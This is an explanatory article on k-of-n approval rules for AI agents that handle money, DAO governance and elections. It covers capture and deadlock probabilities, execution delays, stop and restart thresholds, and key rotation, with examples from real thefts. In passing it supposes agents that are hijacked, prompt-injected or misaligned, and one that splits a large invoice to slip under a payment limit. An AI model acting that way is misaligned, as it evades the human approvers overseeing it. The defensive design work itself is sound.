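# Multi-party approval thresholds for AI agents in elections and DAOs

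## What a k-of-n rule is and why it is proposed for AI agents

A k-of-n rule allows an action only when at least k of n named parties approve it. Organisations use such rules for actions that nobody should be able to take alone, such as launching a missile, opening a bank vault or emptying a shared account. Engineers and researchers now propose them for AI agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools, accounts or keys as well as producing text. Such an agent might pay an organisation's bills, change its rules or handle its votes.

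Suppose a housing cooperative lets an AI agent keep its accounts. The agent finds a roofer's invoice for €40,000 and drafts the payment. Under the cooperative's 2-of-3 rule, the bank's software releases the money only after at least two of the treasurer, the chair and an outside accountant sign. The treasurer and the accountant check the invoice and sign, and the software releases the money.

The three people are the members, and each one's signed consent is an approval. Any two approvals form a quorum, a set that satisfies the rule. The bank's software is the executor, which carries out the action once it has a quorum. Organisations and machines can also be members.

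The parts of a k-of-n rule have different names in different settings. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that manages its funds and rules through programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. It usually decides by votes weighted by tokens. Many DAOs keep money in a multisig, a blockchain account whose program counts separate signatures and acts once there are k. In some electronic elections, the members are called trustees, and each holds part of the key that decrypts the result.

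### Capture and deadlock

A k-of-n rule can fail in two opposite ways. In a capture, an attacker obtains k approvals by theft, deception, coercion or collusion. In a deadlock, fewer than k members can or will approve a legitimate action, so it cannot happen. If n−k members are missing, the remaining k can still approve the action, so it takes n−k+1 missing members to cause a deadlock. In the cooperative, two dishonest members can steal the money, and the roofer can't be paid while two members are on holiday.

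| Rule | Bad members needed for capture | Missing members needed for deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |

It takes k members to capture the group and n−k+1 to deadlock it, and these two numbers always add up to n+1. With n fixed, raising k by one means that capture takes one more member and deadlock takes one fewer. Only a larger n can raise both numbers. A corrupt member can do both kinds of harm, by signing fraudulent payments and refusing honest ones. To withstand c corrupt members, a group needs k to be at least c+1 and at least c members beyond those k, which gives n ≥ 2c+1. So 2-of-3 withstands one corrupt member and 3-of-5 withstands two. The likelihood of capture or deadlock depends on how often members fail and whether they fail together.

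### From missile silos to the AI Act

The best-known ancestor of these proposals is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The US Air Force explains in its nuclear safety instruction, *DAFI91-101* (2020), that the rule is meant to minimise and detect chances for a lone individual to perform an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a weapon. Both people must be certified, authorised and familiar enough with the task to detect a wrong act promptly, and either must step in at once to stop one. Two people who hold only interim certification cannot form a team. The Air Force allows deviations, for instance when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, and wants them reported. Hardware also helps enforce the rule. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, describes missile silos where the crew must turn two keys set too far apart for one person to reach both.

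Banks use a similar arrangement called dual control, or joint custody, in which two employees hold separate keys to a vault or separate halves of its combination. If each guards their part carefully, they can bypass the control only by colluding, according to the FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of the examination manual of the US agency that insures bank deposits. The agency also wants banks to divide the work on a transaction between people, so that the officer who makes a loan neither pays it out nor collects the repayments. Bank software already enforces some of these controls. For example, it can put a hold on a dormant account and refuse a transaction until a second person approves it. An AI agent would be a new source of requests to this fairly old kind of system.

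Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a narrow two-person requirement for remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people without their active involvement by comparing their faces, voices or other biometric data with a database. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person concerned, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

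The requirement covers only remote identification. In the European Commission's examples, this includes comparing stadium camera footage with a database after an incident, but not unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank. The Commission's *Recital 17* page gives the general exclusion for systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. A polling-station tool that compared a voter's face with the voter's own identity card would probably be excluded too. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

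The duty also does not apply yet. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* says the Council gave final approval to a delay for high-risk systems on 29 June 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for this category. Even then, Article 14(5) will govern what people do with a machine's identification of somebody. It is a useful precedent, but it creates no general duty to collect two approvals before an AI agent moves money or publishes a result.

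### Three places an agent can occupy

Proposals for "human approval of AI" often run together three arrangements that need different designs.

In the cooperative, the agent requests actions and the members approve them. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposal for company AI systems, separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to approve it. Under this design, a person must approve high-value transactions and other irreversible steps before they proceed. A rejection ends the operation, and if nobody answers in time, the system either ends it or keeps it on hold.

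The hard part of this arrangement is closing every other route to the executing system. An agent that knows the password to the payment account can make payments without anyone's approval. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a pre-draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu distinguish what a system is able to do (capability) from what it has a legitimate right to do (authority). They argue that without controls at the point of execution, automated systems act up to the limit of their capability. They want the executing system to refuse whenever it cannot complete a check, including during a network outage. The members also need a reliable account of what they are signing, because a manipulated agent that writes the request can mislead all of them at once.

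An agent can also be a member, so that its own approval counts. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) contains a payment scheme of this sort with three possible signers: a person who orders a job, that person's AI assistant, and an underwriter, which covers losses in return for a premium. Writing A, H and U for the signatures of the assistant, the human and the underwriter, the condition for releasing a payment is

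A ∧ (U ∨ H),

that is, the assistant's signature plus at least one of the other two. *Quantifying Trust* calls this 2-of-3 with the assistant as a mandatory signer, but the arithmetic of an ordinary 2-of-3 rule no longer holds. Capture still takes two signers, one of which must be the assistant. Deadlock takes only one, because the human and the underwriter together cannot release anything if the assistant breaks down. The assistant and the underwriter, on the other hand, can release a payment without the human's signature.

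Designers who make an agent a member have to ask who controls its key and what it has in common with the other members. Three agents built on one model may all fall for the same trick, which is called a common-cause failure. Designers also have to stop the agent from approving its own requests. If the cooperative's agent drafted payments and held one of the three votes, a single human signature would complete the quorum.

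Lastly, the agent can be the system that the members halt and restart. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state. A high threshold for halting is dangerous, because if stopping an agent takes three of five members, it keeps running when any three are asleep or undecided. A more sensible design lets one member halt the agent and requires k approvals to restart it. The nuclear rule is lopsided in the same way, since it takes two people to proceed and either one must intervene to stop a wrong act. The drawback is that a single bribed member can keep halting the system, and an attacker may only need to halt an election count at the right moment.

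### The case for the rule

Schrock (2026) makes the fullest case for k-of-n rules in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, a draft specification from a company that develops such a system. An organisation that gives an agent the credentials for irreversible operations creates a single point of failure. Attackers may hijack the agent, it may be misaligned and pursue aims its owners do not share, or it may follow instructions that somebody has hidden in a web page or email, which is called prompt injection. Under a k-of-n rule, the agent cannot act alone in any of these cases. The members judge the proposed action, so they can reject a bad one without knowing what went wrong inside the agent.

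A single human approver would give that protection too, as long as they were honest and careful, but they would replace the machine as the single point of failure. A k-of-n rule avoids this because one stolen key or one bribed official does not make a quorum.

The argument for a k-of-n rule is strongest when nobody can undo the action. Blockchains are an extreme case because a final transaction cannot be rolled back and whoever holds the private key controls the assets, as Algithami (2026) explains in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works. A manipulated agent could drain an account before any human could intervene. Owners of large holdings have moved towards threshold signatures because of the same danger. In these schemes, k holders of key shares jointly produce one signature, and nobody holds the whole key. For an action that is easy to reverse, such as drafting a letter,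 a second and third approver mostly add delay.

Schrock acknowledges that a quorum does not stop k people who collude, an attacker who coerces all k, or one person who has enrolled under several identities. In those cases the organisation has only a signed record of who approved what, which may deter some people and will help an investigation. The FDIC's warning about collusion in bank vaults applies equally here.

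### The first objections

The obvious objection to a k-of-n rule is that it is slow. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical user whose dozens of agents make thousands of decisions a day, and concludes that humans cannot approve every action. A k-of-n rule requires even more approvals, since a thousand actions under a 2-of-3 rule need at least two thousand. Schrock proposes confining quorums to rare actions with grave consequences. This reduces the number of approvals, but urgent actions can still be delayed. An agent that needs to move funds out of an account under attack may not have time to wait for two people to respond. The Air Force's emergency exception suggests that even very strict users of the two-person rule want to be able to bypass it when necessary.

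Adding approvers can also make review less careful, because nobody reads the request if every member assumes that the others have. Schrock accepts that a larger group can spread responsibility so that no one feels decisive, and recommends that organisations watch how quickly members sign and how often they refuse.

The best-supported objection is that human approval can give false assurance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a user study, some participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do freely, what it had to ask about and what it could never do. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under that design, users had approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. These figures do not give the rate at which people approve bad requests, because they leave out the actions that users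 blocked.

Another result from the same study complicates the advice to ask people less often. The standing-rules design showed fewer prompts for overreaching actions than the two comparison designs, and users approved a larger share of the actions they saw. It also blocked less overreach than the ordinary human-in-the-loop design. This may be partly because people saw only the prompts their own earlier rules called for. Each participant decided alone, so the study did not test a k-of-n rule. A second approver would have helped only by noticing something the first one missed.

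### How far practice has got

Some AI agents already need one person's approval for certain actions. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a deployed platform for scientific computing, the agent can edit files in the user's own project without asking, but it needs the user's confirmation to submit a workflow or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where it could otherwise change its own permission settings. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar gate in the coding agent Claude Code, with five permission levels that range from asking before every dangerous action to never asking. Both are 1-of-1 rules. The k-of-n rules with a long operating record, in missile silos and bank vaults, were developed for requests made by humans.

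Most rules that combine the two have not been put into practice. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* and *Quantifying Trust* are research proposals. Schrock's specification has working reference code in three languages, and its test cases include a 2-of-3 quorum, but the code comes from a single team. The specification is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted it, and it expires in March 2027 unless renewed. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents, only 2 of which had reached final status. They add that developers often deploy draft standards anyway, so some blockchain agents may already be running under unfinished rules.

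## Deciding which actions need approval, and from how many

Members can review only a limited number of requests carefully, so an organisation has to decide which of an agent's actions are worth reviewing. It can list all the agent's powers, work out the worst use of each, and choose a safeguard to match.

### Sorting the agent's powers

*Planning & Classification* (Patka, Arone and colleagues), a guide from a group of blockchain security specialists called the Security Alliance (SEAL), advises organisations to start by listing each power, who holds it, what it allows, what limits apply and how much damage a thief could do with it. For an AI agent, the list should also include indirect powers. An agent that cannot make payments but can edit suppliers' bank details can still send the roofer's €40,000 to a thief.

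The organisation then asks whether anyone could reverse each action, how much it could cost, how long it can wait and who would suffer if it went wrong. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, but nobody can undo a final blockchain payment or the disclosure of how someone voted.

Patka and colleagues sort possible losses into four bands, from under $100,000 (low) to over $10 million (critical). These bands suit blockchain projects that hold large sums. They would put the payment for the cooperative's new roof in the low band, although losing that money could wipe out the cooperative's reserves. A small organisation would do better to base the bands on what it can afford to lose. An election office also has to rate harms that have no price, such as a false result.

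The guide sorts decisions by urgency into routine (24 to 48 hours), time-sensitive (2 to 12 hours) and emergency (under 2 hours). Urgency alone is a poor reason to lower a threshold, because a thief can invent an emergency. A fast route should cover only actions that do limited harm if misused, such as a temporary pause.

Some actions mainly affect people who have no say in them, such as a DAO's users or the voters in an election. These people need notice, and time to object or leave. In a second SEAL guide, *Use Case Specific Requirements*, Patka, Arone and colleagues recommend the longest waits for changes that affect users' funds, so that users can withdraw first. They also advise choosing the stricter category when an action falls between two, since an organisation can relax a rule later but cannot undo a theft.

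### Four levels of control

Sorting the actions in this way leads to four levels of control.

| Level | What has to happen | Example in the cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance | The agent acts alone within fixed limits | Buying light bulbs from an approved supplier |
| Objection | The agent announces the action and waits, and any one member can stop it | Booking a repair that the plumber lets customers cancel |
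| Approval | k members sign | Paying the roofer €40,000 |
| Rule change | More than k members sign, and then the executor waits | Adding a member, raising the agent's allowance or replacing the payment software |

An allowance is enough when the organisation could afford the worst total loss. If it could not, but a mistake would remain easy to correct for a day or two, a short delay during which members can object may be enough. This takes members little effort when nothing is wrong, but silence counts as consent, so the agent is effectively acting alone if nobody is watching. Large or irreversible actions therefore need explicit approval from k people.

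Changes to the members, the limits, the software or the rule itself need the strongest protection because they can be used to bypass every other restriction. For example, anyone who can add members can add k of their own and meet the threshold alone. In April 2026, thieves took more than $5 million from Wasabi, a trading platform. MPost's *Wasabi Protocol Exploit Drains Over $5M Across Multiple Chains* reports that one key was enough to give the attacker's program administrative rights, and that the program then replaced the software holding customers' money. An analyst cited there found no multisig or execution delay. Check Point Research's *How an Attacker Drained $50M from a DeFi Protocol Through Role Escalation* describes a 2025 theft in which one stolen key could both grant roles and add destinations for the money.

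A multisig with a threshold of one gives no protection. QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline* lists a May 2026 attack on StablR, which issues digital currency. The account that created new currency had a 1-of-3 rule, so a thief with one key could mint $10 million, and realised about $3 million of it. These three reports point to stolen or leaked keys, and none identifies an AI agent as the cause.

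SEAL's example thresholds rise with the power at stake. Patka and colleagues suggest 2-of-4 for an emergency freeze, 4-of-7 for a large treasury and 7-of-9 or more for software upgrades. These are rules of thumb. For routine changes to a system's settings, one of the two guides suggests 3-of-5 and the other 4-of-7.

The cooperative has only three members, so "more than two" would mean all three, and if one member lost their key, the other two could not replace it. Suppose the cooperative appoints two more members and requires three signatures for payments and four for rule changes. Three corrupt members could then steal money but could not change the membership. Two lost keys would block every rule change, including the one needed to replace them, so the cooperative should replace the first lost key promptly, while four people can still sign.

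### How much an allowance can lose

If an agent has a daily limit L and somebody stops it on day d of a theft, the most it can lose is

maximum loss = L × d.

Suppose the cooperative's agent can spend €1,000 a day and the treasurer reviews its payments every Sunday evening. A thief who takes over the agent on Monday morning can steal €7,000 before the review. If the treasurer needs other signatures to switch the agent off and doesn't get them until Tuesday night, the loss grows to €9,000. A daily review by someone who can stop the agent at once would limit the loss to €1,000.

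Unused allowance can increase the loss. Gnosis Guild's *Allowances*, the documentation for a system that adds permissions to blockchain accounts, describes a balance that refills by a fixed amount each period until it reaches a cap. After a quiet week, the agent may have several days' money available. If the cap is M and the balance refills r times between the start of the theft and the stop, then

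maximum loss = M + L × r.

With a cap of €5,000 and six refills of €1,000 from Tuesday to Sunday, the thief can take €11,000. Setting the cap equal to the daily limit stops unused allowance from building up and reduces that total to €7,000.

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. If the agent can make any payment of up to €5,000 without approval, it can pay a fraudulent €40,000 invoice in eight parts. Even an agent that isn't hostile might do this, because splitting the invoice may be the quickest way to finish its task. A cumulative limit applies to the sum of the payments, so if the limit is €5,000 a week, the first part uses up that week's allowance and the software blocks the second.

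Every way the agent can spend has to draw on the same balance. Otherwise a thief can get around the limit by splitting the payment between suppliers, currencies or several agents. Gnosis Guild's system can convert tokens into one unit, such as dollars, and apply a single cap to them all. The cap then depends on the conversion prices the system uses. The system can also limit how many times an agent calls a function, which helps when the harm comes from repetition, such as sending thousands of messages to voters.

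An organisation can also limit how much money the agent can reach. For treasuries, Patka and colleagues recommend storing most assets in a "cold" account that can only send money to a smaller "hot" account used for payments. If the agent can spend only from the hot account, the most it can lose is that account's balance plus any top-ups. On Morpho's lending platform, a bot may move money between markets within set bounds, and Morpho's *Roles & Capabilities* similarly recommends tight caps on each market to limit the damage the bot could do.

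### The theft that went around a threshold

On 16 November 2026 a thief took about $6.45 million from a multisig without meeting its threshold. The account ran on Safe, a multisig program for Ethereum and similar blockchains. Owners of a Safe account can add modules, which are programs that can move the account's money under their own rules. Safe's *What is a module?* gives the example of an account that needs signatures from three of its five owners but also has a module that lets one administrator's key control it. A thief would target the module, so the account effectively has a threshold of one.

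The November thief used Zodiac Roles, a module that lets chosen keys take particular actions. Basis Desk's *Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M via Compromised Key* (2026) reports that the money left in a single transaction, signed with the key of a long-standing role member. The module checked the transaction against the permissions the account had set and let it through. Zodiac's co-founder Johannes Moormann blamed a compromised key, not a fault in Zodiac's software.

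That is the most likely explanation, but there is little public evidence for it. Whale Alert's *Safe wallet reportedly drained of $6.45M after likely role member key compromise* (2026) also mentions overly permissive settings, but both pages summarise the same Cointelegraph report. CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026) relies partly on a separate blockchain analyst and leaves open whether the module was compromised or badly configured. None of the reports identifies the account's owner or explains how the thief got the key.

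There is no evidence that an AI agent was involved. CoinGape notes that owners can give these permissions to bots as well as people, but none of the reports specifies whether a person or a bot held this key. CoinGape also describes a separate theft in October, in which hackers stole $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Binance said the hackers had used an internal AI tool to reach its systems.

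The November theft is still a warning for anyone giving an AI agent an allowance through a module. A cumulative limit of $50,000 a day would have reduced a one-day loss from $6.45 million to $50,000, if the stolen key could not change the limit. According to the Safe Foundation, the usual number of owners must approve enabling a module. Since a module can create a way around that number, enabling one should be treated as a rule change, even if the module is first used only for small purchases.

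### Stopping and restarting

One member should be able to stop an agent, but restarting it should take k members, because a mistaken stop usually just causes a delay, while a mistaken restart can let the agent destroy anything it can. A one-person stop is also hard to block. In a group of five, an attacker would have to disable all five members to keep the agent running, but only three if stopping it took three.

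A hostile member, or a thief with one member's key, could abuse the one-person stop by halting a fraud-detection agent and then robbing the account. Honest members can also stop an agent by mistake, and this becomes more likely as the group grows. If each member has an independent 2% chance of wrongly stopping the agent in a given month, the chance of at least one false stop that month is about 10% with five members (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 17% with nine.

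At Optimism, which develops a blockchain network built on Ethereum, a transaction enters a queue once k of n members have signed it, and members can cancel it during the wait. Cuesta Cañada (2026) explains in *Timelock Guard* that the first cancellation takes one signature because a quorum may be hard to gather in a crisis. To limit repeated abuse, each further cancellation in a row takes one more signature, and the number returns to one after a transaction succeeds. It never rises above the lower of k and n−k+1, since attackers who control that many members can already cause a capture or a deadlock.

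Suppose a 3-of-5 group has a three-day delay and one hostile member, who can cancel each payment once. The others can then sign a new version, which the hostile member cannot cancel alone, and it goes through three days later. The hostile member can therefore make every payment take about six days instead of three, but cannot block any of them permanently.

The rising threshold is less helpful when the attackers already have a quorum. If three of the five members collude and queue three thefts, the two honest members can cancel the first two, but the third cancellation needs three signatures. When unwanted transactions overwhelm the queue, Cuesta Cañada expects the organisation to pause the whole system and clear the queue later.

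The right threshold for a stop also depends on what it interrupts. Cancelling one transaction inconveniences a few people, while freezing a trading platform may lock up thousands of customers' money, which may be why SEAL's example for a freeze is 2-of-4. Under Recon's *The Right Way To Multisig*, a single signer can act in an emergency, but only by taking protective steps the group approved in advance, such as withdrawing the group's money from another service. Patka and colleagues add that one multisig should not be able to both pause and upgrade software, unless upgrades have to wait. Otherwise, the low threshold suited to a pause would also apply to upgrades, making it easier for attackers to replace the software.

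Another safeguard is to make a stop expire after a day unless a second member confirms it. This limits the harm from a false alarm, but a dangerous agent could restart if no second member responds in time. If an agent can do irreversible damage, it is safer to keep it off until k members approve a restart. Meanwhile, the members can make urgent payments themselves, such as staff wages.

Reducing an agent's authority should generally be easier than increasing it. On Morpho's platform, the person who manages a fund's risks can lower the cap on a lending market immediately but has to wait before raising it. But removing a module from a Safe account takes the account's normal number of signatures, according to Safe's *Zodiac Module Vulnerability*. An organisation that relies on removal as its emergency stop therefore needs k people to be available, and would be better off with a separate pause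 that one member can use.

### How long an execution delay should be

An execution delay gives people time to notice a bad transaction and cancel it. If D is the longest time they might take to notice and R is the longest time they might take to check, decide and cancel, then the delay T has to satisfy

T > D + R.

The delay has to cover the slowest response, not the average one, because a thief can choose when to queue a transaction. Suppose the cooperative's members check the queue at nine o'clock every weekday morning and need up to 12 hours to investigate and cancel. If a thief queued a transaction just after nine on Friday, nobody would see it for 72 hours, so the delay would have to be longer than 84 hours. SEAL's default minimum of three days would be too short for this group unless somebody also checked at weekends.

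Gnosis Pay connects payment cards to customers' own Safe accounts. On 1 June 2026, attackers exploited a flaw that made forged approvals look valid and stole about $1.5 million (Youngman, 2026, *Post-Mortem*). The accounts had an execution delay, but it lasted only three minutes. Its purpose was to let card payments settle, according to Coin Insider.

According to CertiK's *GnosisPay Incident Analysis* (2026), the attacker queued one malicious transaction at 05:26, and it executed at 05:57. Youngman writes that the first alert came at 06:17 UTC and that the cause was found at 08:06. CertiK gives no time zone, but if its times are also in UTC, the alert came 51 minutes after the attacker queued the transaction, and the cause was found after 160 minutes. CertiK also writes that the attacker waited for days, which does not fit its timestamps. Neither account mentions an AI agent.

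A longer delay might not have been enough. The alert Youngman describes was for a large transfer, and once money moves, it is too late to cancel. Patka and colleagues want an immediate alert when a transaction enters the queue, with its full details in readable form. They also want someone outside the organisation to run at least one alert channel, so that a corrupt insider cannot silence them all. Optimism's software keeps a complete list of pending transactions because its developers found that monitoring tools often miss one-off announcements. SEAL also asks whether organisations can page emergency members at any hour and whether they rehearse their response. Both practices should shorten R.

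The delay must cover every route to the money and be hard to remove. Optimism's *Safer Safes* warns that its delay applies to transactions that the owners sign but does not slow down modules. That delay would therefore not have held up the November theft. In OpenZeppelin's widely used blockchain software, any change to the minimum delay must itself wait out the existing delay. Without this protection, attackers could reduce the delay to zero and then steal the money. *ERC-8306*, a draft Ethereum standard, would set a separate delay for each role, so an agent's small purchases need not wait as long as an administrator's changes.

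Delays also hold up repairs to faulty software, so Patka and colleagues would let the normal quorum plus two more members skip the delay in an emergency, which in a 3-of-5 group means all five. Announcing a trade in advance can be expensive too. Algithami notes that blockchain traders can profit by placing their own orders around a pending transaction they can see. A tight allowance may therefore suit a trading agent better than a public delay.

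### Replacing a member

People leave, lose their keys and have them stolen, so every group needs a way to change its membership. This process can be the easiest to attack. A thief can get a place in the group without stealing a key by persuading the group that a member has lost theirs and that the thief's key is the replacement.

In *Signer Rotation Runbook*, Patka, Arone and colleagues ask a member who still has the old key and wants to change it for a message that names the new key and is signed with the old one. This proves little if a thief may have copied the old key, because the thief could sign the message too, so a compromised key should be treated like a lost one. For a lost key, Patka and colleagues suggest a video call with the other members, confirmation through a verified social media account, or another method the group agreed on beforehand.

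SEAL's *General Rules* requires confirmation through several independent channels. A video call and an email are not independent if both come from the member's stolen laptop, and a convincing fake face or voice can be enough to defeat the call. Asking a question agreed in advance or meeting in person is slower but harder to fake. An AI agent that handles the group's messages should not be the only source of this confirmation, since whoever controls the agent could fake the confirmation.

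The order of the changes matters. In a 3-of-5 group, adding the new key first creates a 3-of-6 group in which the thief may still hold a key. Removing the old key first leaves a 3-of-4 group, where two absences cause a deadlock. The runbook recommends making both changes in one transaction when the software allows it. Under the runbook, members also check that nobody has lowered the threshold or removed someone else, and then the new member signs a test transaction.

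Replacing a key carefully conflicts with removing a stolen one quickly. SEAL's deadlines for removing a member range from 48–72 hours in groups that handle emergencies to 14 days in ordinary ones, but a thief may need only minutes. One solution is to let any member suspend a suspect key at once, while replacing it still requires the full process of extra signatures and a delay. The suspension should leave k unchanged so that it does not make capture easier.

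Suspension needs limits as well. If each member can suspend one other, c hostile members can leave as many as 2c people, counting themselves, unavailable to approve payments. The rest can still approve a payment only if n − 2c is at least k. A 3-of-5 group can therefore still make payments with one hostile member, but not with two. Members should report a lost or leaked key to the coordinator immediately and practise signing every quarter, according to *Multisig SOP*, a set of operating procedures for such groups. Practice reveals lost keys before the group needs them.

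If fewer than the required number of members remain, they cannot vote in a replacement. A lost key made the result of a 2025 election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research impossible to decrypt. Optimism's system for blockchain accounts lets a fallback owner, whom the members choose in advance, challenge the group to show that it is still active. If the group does not respond in time, the fallback owner takes over the account and the threshold drops to one. The response period must be at least twice the execution delay, because the response is itself subject to that delay.

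This solves the deadlock, but attackers could take over the fallback owner and hope that the members miss the challenge. Optimism recommends that the fallback owner have stronger security than the group it rescues, and that it be an account that can carry out several steps together, such as another multisig. Once the recovery removes the delay, somebody may also be able to use old signatures from a transaction that the members had cancelled, so the new owner has to invalidate these signatures as part of the takeover.

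*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) considers a gentler form of recovery, in which the threshold falls over time. For example, an account might require three of five keys at first and only two after a year. In one of the paper's models, owners and attackers both gradually lose keys. That is reasonable for owners, who may misplace them, but a thief who has copied a key has a strong reason to keep it safe. If owners lose keys faster than the thief does, lowering the threshold may help the thief more than the owners.

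Departing members can also take secrets with them. A multisig can remove a departing member's key from its list. Wang (2026) points out in *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths* that groups using threshold signatures have to create new key shares or move their assets when the holders change. If a former member has ever seen the whole secret, new shares are not enough, and the group has to move its assets to a new key.

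## Setting k and n

The example thresholds from Patka and colleagues, such as 3-of-5 for a small treasury, depend on what a group controls but not on how reliable its members are. A group that can estimate how often its members lose keys, miss messages or fall for tricks can calculate the chances of capture and deadlock under each rule. It can then weigh those chances by how much harm each failure would do.

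### The two formulas

Let p be the chance that an attacker controls a given member, whether through a stolen key, a bribe or a deception. Assume that p is the same for every member and that members fail independently, so that one member's compromise makes nobody else's more likely. For any particular set of i members, the chance that the attacker controls all of them and none of the others is pⁱ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n,i) such sets, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. A capture takes at least k members, so its probability is the total for every i from k to n:

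P(capture) = Σ C(n,i) pⁱ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i = k to n.

Let q be the chance that a given member is unavailable when a request arrives. A deadlock takes at least n−k+1 missing members, so the same reasoning gives

P(deadlock) = Σ C(n,i) qⁱ(1−q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i = n−k+1 to n.

For the cooperative's original 2-of-3 rule, this example uses illustrative values of p = 0.05 and q = 0.10, though a real group would have to estimate its own. An attacker can control exactly two members in three ways, each with probability 0.05² × 0.95, and all three in one way, with probability 0.05³. The chance of capture is therefore 3 × 0.002375 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or about 0.73%. The same calculation with q gives a deadlock chance of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

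The probabilities p and q usually cover different lengths of time. A thief who steals one key in March can keep it and steal another in October, so p should cover the whole period in which a theft might go unnoticed, perhaps a year. Absences cause a deadlock only if they coincide, so q needs to cover only the time a request can wait. If waiting a week reduced q from 0.10 to 0.02, the chance of deadlock under a 3-of-3 rule would fall from 27.1% to 5.9%. Waiting does not bring back lost keys, however, and they accumulate until the group replaces them.

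### Comparing rules

| Rule | Chance of capture (p = 0.05) | Chance of deadlock (q = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 27.1% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.26% | 0.046% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.019% | 0.27% |
| 9-of-12 | About 4 in 10 billion | 2.6% |

Unanimity makes capture very unlikely, but a 3-of-3 group fails to act on more than a quarter of its requests. SEAL's *Secure Multisig Best Practices* advises against n-of-n rules, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research moved from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 after a key was lost.

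Adding members without raising k makes capture easier. With a threshold of two, a thief needs to control only one pair of members, and a group of three contains three pairs while a group of five contains ten. Moving from 2-of-3 to 2-of-5, the rule for a council at the trading platform Drift, roughly triples the chance of capture, from 0.73% to 2.26%, but reduces the chance of deadlock from 2.8% to 0.046%.

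Raising k and n together can reduce the risks of both capture and deadlock. Both risks are lower with 3-of-5 than with 2-of-3, and lower still with 4-of-7. They can also fall when k/n stays the same. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* simplifies its model by treating 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent, since both require two-thirds of the keys. With the values used here, 4-of-6 has a 0.0086% chance of capture, 1/84 of the chance with 2-of-3, and a 1.6% chance of deadlock, compared with 2.8%. The paper leaves such differences to future research, but they matter to a group choosing its own rule.

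The capture probability calculated for 9-of-12 is too low to take literally. Doubling p to 0.10 makes capture about four times as likely under 2-of-3, but more than 400 times as likely under 9-of-12, because the calculation multiplies at least nine small probabilities together. The calculation also leaves out common-cause failure. If a single software flaw had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing nine of the keys, capture through that flaw would be about 2,700 times as likely as capture through nine separate thefts. Adding members to a group this large does little to protect it from the ways it is likely to fail.

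### Weighing the two costs

Let A be the loss from a capture, B the loss from one held-up request and m the number of requests a year. If p covers a year, then

expected yearly loss = A × P(capture) + m × B × P(deadlock).

Suppose a thief could take €40,000 from the cooperative, which makes five large payments a year, and that delaying one of those payments would cost €200. The expected loss is about €318 a year under 2-of-3 and €276 under 3-of-3. Adding two members reduces it to €55 under 3-of-5 or €83 under 4-of-5, but raises it to €904 if k stays at 2.

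A higher threshold is better for more powerful actions, such as rule changes. If somebody who controlled the cooperative's rules could borrow €400,000 against its building, and one delayed rule change a year would cost €1,000, the expected loss would be €472 under 3-of-5 and €93 under 4-of-5. This supports the cooperative's choice of three signatures for payments and four for rule changes.

There is a quicker way to find the best threshold for a group of fixed size. Raising the threshold from k to k+1 removes one term from the capture sum, the one in which the attacker controls exactly k members. It adds one term to the deadlock sum, the one in which exactly n−k members are missing. Because C(n,k) equals C(n,n−k), these factors cancel, and the extra signature is worth having when

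A / (mB) > qⁿ⁻ᵏ(1−q)ᵏ / [pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

The left-hand side is the cost of a capture divided by the yearly cost of holding up every request. For five members with p = 0.05 and q = 0.10, a third signature is worth having once this ratio exceeds 0.38, a fourth once it exceeds 65 and a fifth once it exceeds about 11,000. Rough estimates of cost are often good enough. The cooperative's ratio for payments is 40, and 3-of-5 would remain its best five-member rule even if that estimate were too high by a factor of 100.

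The same calculation supports letting one member stop an agent. For a stop, "capture" means somebody halts the agent wrongly, and "deadlock" means nobody can halt it when they should. With five members, a threshold of one is best if failing to stop the agent would do more than about 450 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio seems plausible for an agent that could empty an account, but less so for one that runs a busy trading platform.

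### Mistakes and unequal members

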